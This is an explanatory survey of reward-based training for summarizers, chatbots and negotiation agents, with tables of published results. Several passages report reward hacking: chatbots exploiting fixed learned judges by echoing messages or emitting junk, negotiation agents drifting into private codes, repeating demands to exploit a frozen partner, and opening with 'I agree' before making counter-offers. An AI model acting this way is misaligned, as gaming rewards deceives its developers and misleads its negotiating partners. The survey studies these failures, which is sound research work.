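| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 42.24 | 17.78 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 45.62 | 16.30 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and question answering, equal weights | 43.36 | 18.06 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| ROUGE-L and question answering, fitted weights | 42.71 | 17.81 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Human reference | – | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

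Training with the ROUGE-L reward raised ROUGE-1 by more than three points, but readability fell sharply. The summaries often began sensibly and then became meaningless. Relevance fell far less, perhaps because the fragments still contained important names and events. ROUGE-2 fell by 1.5 points, so in this case a second automatic score indicated a problem.

Scialom and colleagues describe all their reward-trained models as mixed, but their paper does not give the weight for the ROUGE-L model. If $w$ was 0.0016, as in the 2017 study, a mixture of that strength failed to protect readability in a different network. The model could also have been trained almost entirely on the reward. In either case, the result confirms that training on ROUGE-L can ruin a summarizer that starts from likelihood training. It does not support the idea that a tiny likelihood term reliably prevents this.

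For the question-answering rewards, Scialom and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which worked better than the 0.9984 they also tried. The likelihood loss has the weight $1-\gamma$, so $w$ was 1, more than 600 times the value in the 2017 study. The good readability of these models could therefore come from the heavier likelihood term, the different reward or both. They took the 0.5 as a sign that a better reward removes the need for likelihood training to keep summaries readable, but their formula implies the opposite, because a lower $\gamma$ gives likelihood training more weight.

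Comparing the two question-answering models isolates the effect of the reward, since both had $w=1$. Readability was one point higher with the fitted weights, a statistically significant difference. The improvement probably came from giving ROUGE-L a smaller share of the reward.

Other studies compared a mixed model with a likelihood-trained one, and their results differ. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) kept a likelihood term in all their reward training to protect readability. Their rewards were a version of ROUGE that gives important words more weight and a score for whether the summary follows logically from the reference. Raters compared their model's summaries of 100 articles with those of the pointer-generator, a well-known likelihood-trained system. They found the mixed model's summary more readable for 54 articles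 and the pointer-generator's for 33, and couldn't tell the two apart for the other 13. For relevance, they preferred the mixed model's summary for 55 articles and the pointer-generator's for 34.

Kryściński and colleagues used the same $\gamma$ of 0.9984 as the 2017 study, and their mixed model scored lower than the pointer-generator on readability, 6.35 to 6.76. But part of their reward was for phrases that do not appear in the article, and about 39% of the four-word sequences in their summaries were new, against 10% for the pointer-generator. The pointer-generator copies most of its text from professional journalists, so its sentences are likely to be readable however it was trained. Neither comparison provides much evidence about the likelihood term, because neither study rated a reward-only model.

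A mixed model can also produce garbled text. The summaries that Chaganty and colleagues collected include one that the mixed model from the 2017 study generated about the television series *Mad Men*. It describes the show as "the end of a series of an era" and ends in disconnected words. Crowd workers asked to correct it changed almost everything.

Another way to protect grammar is to train the part of the system that writes sentences without the reward. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) uses the reward to train one network to choose sentences from the article. A second network, trained only on likelihood, rewrites them. Raters preferred the system's summaries to the pointer-generator's on readability and relevance. The paper omits the 2017 reward-only model from its table of scores because of that model's poor readability.

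This design stops the reward from breaking up sentences, but a poor reward can still lead the model to choose the wrong ones. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) examined 2,500 summaries that people had rated, including some from the likelihood and mixed models of the 2017 study. ROUGE-L correlated only weakly with the ratings, at about 0.27. ROUGE is much better at ranking whole systems, where errors on single summaries average out, but reward training depends on the score of each summary.

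They then trained a network to predict the ratings and used the predicted ratings as the reward for choosing sentences, leaving the rewriting network unchanged. ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2, while the average human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20 on a scale from 1 to 3. The test covered only 20 articles with three raters, but the difference in ratings was statistically significant. Six of the 20 summaries from the system trained on ROUGE contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the system trained on predicted ratings.

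## Chatbots trained on simulated conversations

The news summarizers became unreadable when reward training replaced likelihood training, but chatbots produced degenerate text under likelihood training itself. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* that likelihood-trained chatbots answer all kinds of messages with "I don't know", and that two of them conversing soon get stuck in a loop. In one published example, both sides repeat "See you later" indefinitely.

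Dull replies are common in the training data and fit almost any message. Suppose 2% of people would answer a question with "I don't know", while everyone else would give one of a thousand specific answers, each with a probability of about 0.1%. A model that matches people perfectly would produce the dull reply only about 2% of the time when sampled. Greedy generation and beam search look for the most probable reply, so they could return "I don't know" every time. The excess of dull replies therefore results from combining likelihood training with a search for probable text.

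### From film subtitles to simulated conversations

Li and his co-authors trained their chatbot in stages, starting with likelihood training on about 80 million pairs from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles. In each pair, the source is two consecutive lines and the target is the next line.

The researchers next trained the model with a reward that discourages dull replies. The reward, which they call mutual information, adds the log-probability of the reply given the preceding lines to that of the preceding message given the reply. A separate network, trained with sources and targets swapped, computes the second probability. "I don't know" scores badly because it gives little clue to what the other person said. For this training, the researchers used a learned baseline and MIXER's schedule. They started the simulated conversations from the resulting model because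 samples from the plain likelihood model would have been too alike to learn much from.

In the last stage, two copies of the model conversed. The program gave one copy an opening message from the subtitles, passed its reply to the other copy, and so on. Each copy saw only the two latest turns. Conversations were two turns long at first and later grew to five at most, with five candidate replies at each turn. The researchers stopped at five turns because that already allows $5^5=3{,}125$ conversations. For the openings, they started with 10 million messages and kept the 800,000 that were least likely to elicit "I don't know what you are talking about" from the likelihood model.

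If $a_i$ is the reply at turn $i$, $c_i$ the two turns before it and $R_i$ its reward, the gradient is roughly

$$\nabla J\approx\sum_i\nabla\log p(a_i\mid c_i)\sum_{j}R_j$$

Every reply thus receives credit for the whole conversation. "I'm 16" is a good answer to "How old are you?", but "I'm 16, why are you asking?" makes a good next turn more likely, and this gradient can reward the longer reply for that effect.

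The researchers considered Q-learning, another family of reinforcement learning methods, but rejected it because they started from a network trained by maximum likelihood. In Q-learning, the network's output for each action estimates the total future reward. A likelihood-trained network outputs probabilities, which can differ from those totals by orders of magnitude, so its parameters would be a poor starting point for Q-learning. Such a network does suit a policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE, which needs probabilities as outputs.

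### Three hand-written rewards

The reward in the simulated conversations has three parts. Let $a$ be the new reply, $q$ the message it answers and $p$ the same speaker's previous turn. $S$ is a hand-made list of eight dull replies, and vertical bars denote the length of a list or text. The probability $p_{\text{lik}}$ comes from the frozen likelihood-trained model and $p_{\text{back}}$ from the backward model.

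$$r_1=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{1}{|s|}\log p_{\text{lik}}(s\mid a)$$

$$r_2=-\log\cos(h_p,h_a)$$

$$r_3=\frac{1}{|a|}\log p_{\text{lik}}(a\mid p,q)+\frac{1}{|q|}\log p_{\text{back}}(q\mid a)$$

The total is $0.25\,r_1+0.25\,r_2+0.5\,r_3$.

Ease of answering, $r_1$, is high when a dull reply is unlikely to come next. The reward for new information, $r_2$, depends on the cosine between the encoder's vectors for two successive turns by the same speaker. It is zero when the vectors point the same way (a cosine of 1), 0.7 at a cosine of 0.5, and 2.3 at a cosine of 0.1. Because the reward keeps growing as the cosine approaches zero, an abrupt change of subject could receive a higher reward than a remark that develops the topic.

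The coherence reward, $r_3$, reuses the mutual-information score. The researchers included it to avoid replies that earned high rewards while being ungrammatical or incoherent. The score's forward half is the average log-probability per word that the frozen likelihood model gives the reply. This stage does not use human replies directly, but likelihood training still constrains the language through this reward.

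Here is an example with invented figures, for three replies to "How old are you?". In each case $r_2$ is 0.7.

| Reply | $r_1$ | Forward half of $r_3$ | Backward half of $r_3$ | Total | Total without forward half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know what you are talking about | 1.0 | −0.5 | −4.0 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| I'm 16, why are you asking? | 3.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| old are you how old | 2.0 | −6.0 | −0.2 | −2.4 | 0.6 |

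The sensible reply scores highest under the full reward, but the garbled echo would score highest without the forward half, because a message is easiest to identify from a copy of it.

In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained a Transformer on Reddit discussions and then tried policy-gradient training with the backward probability as the only reward. The reward rose steadily while the model learned to repeat the user's message. The researchers say that recurrent networks did not develop this problem with the same kind of training, and they suspect that the Transformer's greater capacity caused it. The result doesn't prove that a forward term would have prevented the repetition.

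The $r_3$ term also restrains the model less than a likelihood loss on human replies would. Its forward half is an average over words, so a single bad word lowers it less in a long reply than in a short one. It also doesn't discourage the model from settling on a single reply to each message.

### Longer conversations

Li and his co-authors tested three systems: the likelihood-trained model, a mutual-information system and the model trained on simulated conversations. To measure conversation length, they started 1,000 conversations between two copies of each system. A conversation ended when one side gave a dull reply from a list of eight phrases, or when two successive turns by the same side shared more than 80% of their words. Each conversation was limited to fewer than eight turns. They measured diversity as the number of different words, or different pairs of adjacent words, divided by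 the total number of words generated.

| System | Turns | Different words | Different word pairs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 2.68 | 0.0062 | 0.015 | 1.17 |
| Mutual information | 3.40 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 1.44 |
| Simulated conversations | 4.48 | 0.017 | 0.041 | 1.28 |

The researchers put little weight on BLEU, since a good reply may share no words with the one in the film. They note that reward training on conversations lowered the BLEU score. The score was lower than that of the mutual-information system but still higher than that of likelihood training.

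Three crowd workers judged each item in the human comparisons, which set the model trained on conversations against the mutual-information system:

| What raters compared | Items | Conversation-trained model better | Mutual information better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 500 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to answer | 500 | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a five-turn conversation | 200 | 72% | 12% | 16% |

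The four-point lead on single replies could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 4 points if the 500 items are independent. On whole conversations, the lead is 60 points with a standard error of about 5, so the preference there is clear.

Some conversations still fell into loops. In one published example, the two sides keep asking each other's name and age, and both always answer that they are Daniel and twelve years old. The reward for new information compares only successive turns by one speaker, so it does not penalize a cycle that alternates between two questions, and the network's context is too short to detect the repetition. Both of the longer conversations that the paper presents as successes also reach "I don't know what you are talking about" by the seventh turn. The researchers also saw some drift to less relevant topics and concluded that hand-written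 rewards could not cover everything that makes a conversation good.

### What the gains in length are worth

The length test measures nearly the same things as the reward. A conversation ends when a reply is dull, which $r_1$ makes less likely, or repetitive, which $r_2$ penalizes. The rise from 3.40 to 4.48 turns therefore shows that reward training worked on new openings, but it is weak evidence of better conversation, because a chatbot that changed the subject at random every turn would also do very well on this test.

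The human ratings are much better evidence, because the raters did not apply the reward's formulas. But they read conversations between two copies of the same model, the situation it was trained for. A mutual-information system that starts looping on the third turn will look bad in a five-turn transcript, so much of the 72% may reflect the absence of loops, which would still be an improvement. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a doctoral dissertation describing the experiment, also reports that workers earned a bonus for agreeing with one another in the test of which reply was easier to answer. The bonus might have encouraged them to pick whichever reply ended in a question, as the model's replies often did.

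The experiment provides little evidence about which parts of the training mattered. Every reward-trained model started from likelihood training and used the coherence reward, so the experiment did not measure how bad the language would have become without one or the other. In the diversity test and the sample conversations, the comparison system was the likelihood model with its beam-search candidates reordered by mutual information, not the model that had already been through mutual-information training. If the raters saw the same system, their preference reflects the combined effect of two reward stages.

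### People in place of the second bot

Xu, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, rebuilt the 2016 system from unofficial code and trained it on conversations from a Chinese forum. Raters found 39% of its replies senseless, irrelevant or ungrammatical, against 48% for a plain likelihood-trained model, and 14% informative and interesting, against 4%. Reward training therefore improved single replies over plain likelihood training, but another likelihood-trained model, with a network designed to vary its replies, did better than both (35% and 18%). The rebuilt system's conversations lasted 4.36 turns with a copy of itself and 4.54 with people, and they report that its simulated conversations quickly fell into loops.

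One chatbot uses one network to choose a type of turn, such as a question that changes the subject, and another to write the sentence. Only the first network was trained with a reward, partly to stop the wording from drifting away from human language. The reward favoured long conversations with relevant replies. This training lengthened simulated conversations from 7.36 to 7.87 turns and conversations with people from 5.24 to 5.58. Raters then found more replies informative and interesting (27%, up from 24%), but also more that made no sense or were irrelevant (34%, up from 28%). The reward still favoured abrupt changes of subject, even though the sentence-writing network was frozen. Conversations with people were about two turns shorter than the chatbot's conversations with a copy of itself, so simulated length overstates how long a person will want to continue.

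Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019) used a more demanding test in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*. They had people chat freely with each bot and then rate it from 1 to 7. In training, a likelihood-trained chatbot talked with a fixed copy of itself and earned five hand-written rewards, for positive emotion, asking questions, not repeating itself, staying close to its partner's meaning and avoiding toxic language. This stage used no likelihood loss. Saleh and colleagues compared ordinary REINFORCE, which adjusts the choice of words, with a method that also adjusts a vector the network samples before it writes each reply.

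| Training | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relevance to the user's message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 2.84 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 2.47 | 14.27 |
| REINFORCE on words | 2.89 | 4.47 | 3.67 | 2.80 | 13.84 |
| Words and whole-reply vector | 2.91 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 2.67 | 14.49 |

The totals are close, and without margins of error their order may not mean much. The exception is diversity, which fell by 0.76 under REINFORCE. Fluency hardly changed, so starting from maximum-likelihood training was enough to preserve it in these chatbots, at least with these rewards and this much training.

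Rewarding the chatbot only for asking questions did more harm. Trained this way with REINFORCE, it asked one question over and over, and its total rating fell to 9.80. With the same reward, the method that also adjusts the whole-reply vector reached 14.14, so the outcome depended heavily on how the training procedure explored.

*Learning as Conversation* (2022) keeps a likelihood loss during simulated conversations between a teacher bot and a student bot. The stated reason is that reward training alone would make the teacher inarticulate and ungrammatical. The reward comes from text in a new subject area and the likelihood loss from ordinary human dialogues, so the likelihood loss preserves how the teacher talks but does not supply the content.

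### A learned judge

Hand-written rewards can leave something out, so a program could instead learn the reward from human conversation. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) trained a second network to distinguish human replies from the chatbot's. The reward for a reply is this network's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it. The approach comes from adversarial training in image generation, where one network learns to produce pictures that another cannot distinguish from real ones.

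Both networks start with training of their own. The chatbot learns from OpenSubtitles by likelihood, and the judge learns from human replies and samples of the chatbot's output. The main loop then repeats these steps:

1. Update the judge five times. Each time, the program takes a human reply from the data, has the chatbot generate another for the same context, and trains the judge to label them correctly.
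2. Have the chatbot generate a reply to a new context, get the judge's score, and apply a REINFORCE update with a learned baseline.
3. Apply an ordinary likelihood update on the human reply to that context.

To see what the judge's reward favours, suppose the judge is perfect and sees equal numbers of human and machine replies. If people give reply $y$ with probability $q(y)$ and the chatbot gives it with probability $p(y)$, the judge's score is

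$$D(y)=\frac{q(y)}{q(y)+p(y)}$$

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Right in the Right Way* to analyse a similar method for large language models. If people say "I don't know" 2% of the time and the chatbot says it 20% of the time, the score is 0.09. A specific answer that people give 0.2% of the time and the chatbot gives 0.05% of the time scores 0.8. The reward therefore discourages whatever the chatbot overuses. It also changes as the chatbot changes, so no single reply can keep scoring highly. Damani and colleagues make the same point about large language models, where the judge can learn to recognize any feature that occurs suspiciously often.

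### Why the judge was not enough

Without the likelihood update in step 3, training broke down and the chatbot's perplexity shot up after a few hours, even though it had started from a likelihood-trained model. According to Li and colleagues, a few bad updates make the chatbot worse, and the judge then classifies nearly all its replies as machine-generated. Every sample gets a score close to zero, so the chatbot can't learn from the scores which replies would be better, and it is very unlikely to sample a good one by chance.

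The same flat reward stops a randomly initialized model from learning, but here it appeared after training had started well. With BLEU or ROUGE, the reward for a given text never changes, and likelihood training beforehand was enough to get useful scores. With a judge that keeps improving, those scores can disappear, so the chatbot needed likelihood updates throughout training.

The researchers derived step 3 by having the judge assign a reward of 1 to the human reply. This step, which they call teacher forcing, amounts to a likelihood update, so the procedure alternates between the two losses with a mixing weight of about 1. The likelihood update is probably stronger in practice than the REINFORCE update. If the judge scores a sampled reply at 0.15 and the baseline is 0.10, REINFORCE multiplies that reply's gradient by 0.05, a twentieth of the weight on the human reply. The researchers also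 proposed a variant in which the judge scores the human reply, and the chatbot learns from that reply only if its score is above the baseline.

Another refinement gives each word its own reward. If a chatbot answers "what's your name" with "I don't know", the word "I" need not be penalized, because it could have begun a good answer. Training the judge on unfinished replies was fast but made it less accurate. Rollouts like those Liu and colleagues used for captions worked better. They involved completing each partial reply five times, or 100 completions for a 20-word reply, so the researchers spread the work over eight graphics processors.

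### Ratings of the judge-trained chatbot

Three crowd workers per item again compared the judge-trained chatbot with a mutual-information system. They preferred the chatbot 62% of the time and the other system 18% on 200 single replies, and 72% and 10% on three-turn simulated conversations. The 2016 rewards had improved only whole conversations, and Li and colleagues take the gain on single replies as a sign that a learned reward is more general.

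That is plausible, but the two studies differ in other ways. In 2017, the researchers removed training replies shorter than five words, gave less weight to replies made of common words and penalized repeated words during generation. They applied these measures to the likelihood-trained models too, so the measures should not account for the whole lead. However, no system received the same additional likelihood updates without the judge's reward, so part of the gain could come from longer likelihood training. *Teaching Machines to Converse* also reports that raters were told to prefer replies specific to the message, which counts against dull ones.

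For an automatic test, the researchers trained a separate evaluator to tell each system's replies from human ones. A higher evaluator error rate is better for the chatbot, up to 50%, which is chance level. Because nonsense can also cause errors, they also measured how accurately a program could tell the system's replies from human replies picked at random.

| System | Evaluator's error | Accuracy against random human replies |
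|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, beam search | 3.7% | 94.2% |
| Likelihood, greedy | 4.9% | 94.5% |
| Likelihood, sampled | 37.2% | 67.9% |
| Mutual-information reordering | 7.3% | 95.3% |
| Judge's reward on whole replies | 8.0% | 94.5% |
| Judge's reward on each word | 9.8% | 95.2% |

Sampling from the likelihood model gives by far the highest error, but its replies are sometimes incoherent or irrelevant, as the last column reflects. The other systems are all easy to recognize as machines. The 2.5-point gap between word-level rewards and mutual information is also small given that the evaluator's own error rate was off by an average of 19 points on four checks with known right answers. The human ratings are better evidence of the improvement.

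The chatbot trained with word-level rewards still gave dull replies. When asked what had caused an explosion, it answered that it didn't know if it was a coincidence. The same method brought no clear gain in preliminary experiments on translation. The researchers guess that a learned judge helps most where many different outputs are acceptable, because that is where a likelihood-trained system's output differs most from human text.

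### Judges that stand still

A fixed judge is much easier to exploit than one that keeps learning. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) continued training Blenderbot, a likelihood-trained chatbot, using only the scores of fixed learned judges. Blenderbot learned to copy the user's message, give the same reply to everything, or fill in a template. One judge, which came from adversarial training, gave human replies in a set of everyday conversations an average score of 0.0006, but gave a string of exclamation marks and mild swearing 0.435. These results are close to worst cases, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and kept the highest-scoring of ten runs for each judge.

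Large language models make more capable judges, but the models trained against them can still exploit them. In *Echo-N1* (2025), a general-purpose model scored how human a chatbot sounded, and the reward kept rising while the output became strange. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a large model compare each generated message with the one a real user had written. The model being trained also exploited this judge in early trials, so they capped the reward so that a message gained nothing by seeming more human than the real one. Training began from a likelihood-trained model and included a penalty for unusual length. When people tried to pick the real user's chat message, they chose the generated one 57% of the time after reward training, up from 49% before it.

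Human-likeness is also a limited goal. Damani and colleagues trained a model to repair computer programs with a judge's score as the only reward. Its repairs were short, like those of human programmers, but it fixed no more bugs than before.

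## Negotiation and guessing games: reward training between agents

The rewards for open-ended chat all tried to measure what makes a good reply. In a negotiation, the reward can instead be the points each side gets from the final deal, regardless of wording. This reward is harder to dispute, but it doesn't reward chatbots for keeping to ordinary English, because two bots that made deals in a private code would score just as well.

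### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

In June 2017, Lewis and colleagues published an experiment in which two players divide five to seven objects. Each player has private values for the objects, and the values of the whole pile add up to 10. One game had a book, a hat and three balls. To the first player, the book was worth 6 points, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. To the second, the book was worth 3, the hat 1 and each ball 2. If the first player takes the book and the hat and the second takes the balls, the score is 10 to 6.

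The players exchange messages until one of them declares a deal, and then each separately enters the agreed split. Both get zero points if their entries differ or if they give up, which they can do after ten turns. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played 5,808 of these games and received a small bonus for a maximum score. They reached a deal 80% of the time and averaged 6.0 points.

The researchers first trained a recurrent network on these dialogues by maximum likelihood. Given one player's values, it learned to predict every word both players wrote, while another part of the network predicted the final split. The model wrote fluent English but compromised too easily. One reason may be that there are only a few ways to accept an offer but many ways to make a new one. An acceptance can therefore be more probable than any single counter-offer, just as "I don't know" can be the most probable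 reply in open-ended chat.

### Self-play with two safeguards

For reward training, a copy of the likelihood model negotiated with another copy, and REINFORCE adjusted the first one after each dialogue. If the learner earns $r$ points and its running average is $\mu$, the weight on the word at position $t$ of a dialogue with $T$ words is

$$R_t=0.95^{\,T-t}\,(r-\mu)$$

The running average is the baseline, and the first factor gives later words more weight. In a dialogue of 50 words, about the human average, the first word gets 8% of the weight of the last. Training used 4,086 simulated conversations.

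Lewis and colleagues kept the language human partly by doing a likelihood update after every four reward updates. They also froze the partner, because they had found that updating both agents made their language diverge from human language.

This could happen because the reward is the same whether the bots use English or a code they both share. If both bots swapped the words "hat" and "ball" in everything they read and write, they would reach the same deals and earn the same points. The same is true of any rearrangement of the vocabulary. When both bots are learning, one can adapt to the other's odd use of a word, which can then become part of how they make deals. A frozen partner responds sensibly only to language like that in its training data, so a new code would usually earn the learner nothing. The likelihood updates make human uses of each word more probable whatever the partner does.

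### Better scores against a bot than against people

The researchers tested the agents on new sets of objects and values, against both the likelihood model and people who believed they were negotiating with another person. They also tried rollouts, which resemble the trial endings used for captions but take place during the negotiation itself. The program samples ten possible messages, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the message with the best average result. In this table, each score is the agent's average followed by its partner's, counting failed negotiations as zero:

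| Agent | Score against likelihood model | Deals | Score against people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Likelihood with rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward training with rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reward training raised the agent's average score by 1.7 points against the likelihood model but lowered it by 0.4 against people. With people, the reward-trained agent scored slightly more per deal than the likelihood model (6.4 points compared with 6.2), but it reached fewer deals. At the likelihood model's deal rate, it would have averaged about 4.9.

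Lewis and colleagues write that reward-trained agents outperformed likelihood-trained ones in negotiations with people. The reward-trained agents did score more points per completed deal, particularly with rollouts (8.0). Over all negotiations, however, neither scored as high as the plain likelihood model, and likelihood training with rollouts had the highest average. The published scores have no margins of error. Since many negotiations end with a score of zero, the standard deviation is probably around 3.5 points, and establishing a difference of 0.4 would take nearly 600 conversations per agent.

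The reward-trained agents, especially with rollouts, tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The likelihood model often gave in, but people preferred to walk away with nothing. With rollouts, the reward-trained agent also annoyed its human partners by beginning messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, a message that opens this way usually ends the bargaining, so a simulated partner was likely to accept whatever followed. Some behaviour looked more skilful, as when an agent asked for an object that was worthless to it and later conceded it as a supposed compromise.

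The measured change in language was small. Reward training raised perplexity on human test dialogues from 5.47 to 5.86, making the average word of human text about 7% less probable. Ranking whole human messages by probability showed no drift, as the correct message's average position among 2,083 candidates was 521.8 before reward training and 517.6 after it. Lewis and colleagues also warn that higher perplexity may reflect different choices about what to say rather than worse English.

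These figures describe training with both safeguards in place. The paper gives no numbers for the divergence that occurred when both agents learned. It also does not test the system with only one safeguard removed, so it can't show whether the likelihood updates were necessary once the partner was frozen, or whether they would have been enough with two learning agents.

### The 2017 headlines

That summer, the divergence became international news. Gizmodo collected headlines in which Facebook engineers panicked and shut down their bots after the bots developed a language. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, recalls similar headlines and says the alleged emergency never happened.

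In some early experiments the reward covered only the negotiation, and after thousands of conversations the bots were using English words in ways people would not. The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, so they stopped those experiments and changed the training. Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, told Snopes at the time, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." Another, Dhruv Batra, objected in a post quoted by Business Standard that changing an experiment's parameters is not "shutting down AI". In eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, a Facebook spokesperson also said that a private language was not what the researchers had set out to study.

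The timing also contradicts the story of a sudden shutdown. Facebook described the divergence when it announced the research in mid-June, weeks before the alarming headlines. It also explained that freezing the partner and training on human language prevented the divergence.

It is less clear how much of a language the bots had. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* reproduces an exchange that *The Atlantic* printed on 20 June. One bot wrote "i can i i everything else", and the other answered "balls have zero to me", repeating "to me" eight times. Batra suggested that repetition could stand for quantity, so saying "the" five times might mean five copies of an object. Kahn translates a similar message as a request for three objects, with the rest going to the partner. These readings are plausible, but the paper does not test whether the number of repetitions matched the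 deals. Some of the repetition could be degenerate text that did not lower the score.

### A guessing game with two learning agents

Three months before the negotiation paper, Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had trained two agents that both kept learning. One agent, the answerer, has access to a photograph. The other, the questioner, gets only a one-sentence caption and asks ten questions. After each answer, the questioner predicts a list of numbers that describes the photograph's content, which the researchers compute with an image-recognition network. Both agents receive the same reward:

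$$r_t=d(\hat y_{t-1},y)-d(\hat y_t,y)$$

Here $y$ is the true list, $\hat y_t$ the prediction after round $t$, and $d$ the distance between them. The reward for an exchange is positive if it brings the prediction closer to the true list and negative if it leads the questioner to a worse prediction.

As a first check, Das and colleagues trained agents from scratch, with no human language, on a much simpler game. The 64 possible pictures combined four shapes, four colours and four styles, and the questioner had to name two of a picture's three attributes. The questioner could use only the symbols X, Y and Z, and the answerer only the numbers 1 to 4. The agents quickly learned to play perfectly. For example, X became a question about colour, and the answer 1 meant purple. When the answerer had 64 or more symbols, it ignored the questions and used one symbol for each complete picture.

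Reward training can therefore succeed without likelihood training when there are only a few possible messages, because random trials often find useful ones. But the code it produced was arbitrary, and nobody could have understood it without studying the game.

For real photographs, Das and colleagues started with likelihood training on human conversations about 68,000 images. They then introduced reward training on a schedule much like MIXER's, but switched from likelihood to reward between rounds of conversation instead of between words. At first, the likelihood loss covered the first nine rounds and the reward only the tenth. The switch moved one round earlier each epoch until the reward covered all ten. They explain in a supplement that they then trained for five more epochs with captions generated by a program and no human text.

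They describe both the likelihood training and the gradual schedule as crucial for meaningful dialogue, but they give no scores on real photographs for training that omits either one. They did compare likelihood training alone with the full procedure. After ten rounds, the reward-trained pair's prediction ranked the correct photograph over 3% higher among about 9,500 test images. The likelihood-trained pair often got stuck repeating itself. In one conversation about a skateboarder, its questioner asked about the colour of his shoes five times in a row and got the answer "Black" each time. The reward-trained answerer also gave fewer safe replies such as "I can't tell", which match many human answers but do not help identify the photograph.

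In a test of whether people could follow these conversations, participants read a dialogue and guessed which of 16 photographs it described. The correct photograph ranked 3.70 on average in their guesses for the likelihood-trained pair and 2.73 for the reward-trained pair. This improvement is good evidence that the words kept their ordinary meanings, because a private code would have made the guesses worse. It is weaker evidence about grammar, since a few correct nouns may be enough to identify a picture.

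Das and colleagues also measured how well each answerer predicted human answers to human questions. The model ranked 100 possible answers by probability, and a lower average rank for the human answer is better:

| Answerer's training | Questioner | Average rank of human answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | Likelihood only | 21.83 |
| Reward, after the gradual schedule | Also learning | 21.54 |
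| Reward, after the gradual schedule | Frozen | 21.52 |
| Weighted sum, $w=0.1$ | Frozen | 21.13 |

Reward training did not make the answerer worse at this test, even though the last stage used no human text. Keeping a likelihood term improved the rank by another 0.39. The sample answers fit this result. When a person asked what else was in a picture of a kitchen, the fully reward-trained answerer replied "Toilet, toilet, toilet and top of toilet paper". The answerer with the likelihood term replied "Wall", which is dull but not garbled. The human answer was a knife block and some recipe binders.

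It is unclear why two learning agents kept to English in the guessing game but not in the negotiation experiments. The gradual schedule may have helped, as may the English caption that the questioner receives at the start of each game. The reward after every round may also have helped, because it gives a more precise signal than one score for a whole negotiation. Choosing between these explanations would require versions of either game that change one factor at a time. The amount of training does not seem to explain the difference, since a single epoch of the guessing game covered tens of thousands of photographs.

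### The same negotiations, with the drift measured

In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) repeated the negotiation experiment with a different network and reported how much the language changed. They used the 2017 data, a frozen likelihood-trained partner and the same ratio of four reward updates to one likelihood update.

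The average score rose from 3.75 to 7.61, and the share of successful deals rose from 59% to 86%. But perplexity also rose, from 5.23 to 8.23, so the average word of human text became about 36% less probable, compared with 7% in the original experiment. The agent used 5 different messages across all the test negotiations, down from 109.

With so few messages, the agent had found a weakness in its partner. In one sample dialogue it wrote "I need the hat and ball" three times, until the partner gave up both objects and the agent earned all 10 points. The safeguards had kept the agent's English intelligible but had not stopped it from repeating a few demands that worked on this partner. People had walked away from similar tactics in 2017.

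The later experiment used different learning rates and a different gradient cap, so the same four-to-one schedule may have done less to keep the language close to human text. Zhao and colleagues also chose their final models by performance in validation negotiations, which may have favoured versions that had moved further from it.

One proposal is to plot reward against perplexity over the course of training. For each perplexity limit, the plot gives the highest reward reached by any saved version of the model below that limit. A single final score doesn't show whether the agent reached nearly the same reward earlier, with much less change to its language.

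### Rewarding plans instead of words

The alternative that Zhao and colleagues tested separates the decision about what to say from the writing of the sentence. For each turn, the network first samples a plan $z$ from the conversation so far, $c$, and then writes a message $x$ from the plan:

$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_z p(x\mid z)\,p(z\mid c)$$

A plan consists of ten variables with 20 possible values each. The values have no assigned meaning, and the network learns how to use them during likelihood training. Reward training then changes only $p(z\mid c)$, the choice of plan, and not the part that writes sentences. It also has to assign credit to far fewer choices, since a negotiation contains only a few turns but dozens of words. Xu and colleagues' chatbot used the same principle, but people had defined its types of turn.

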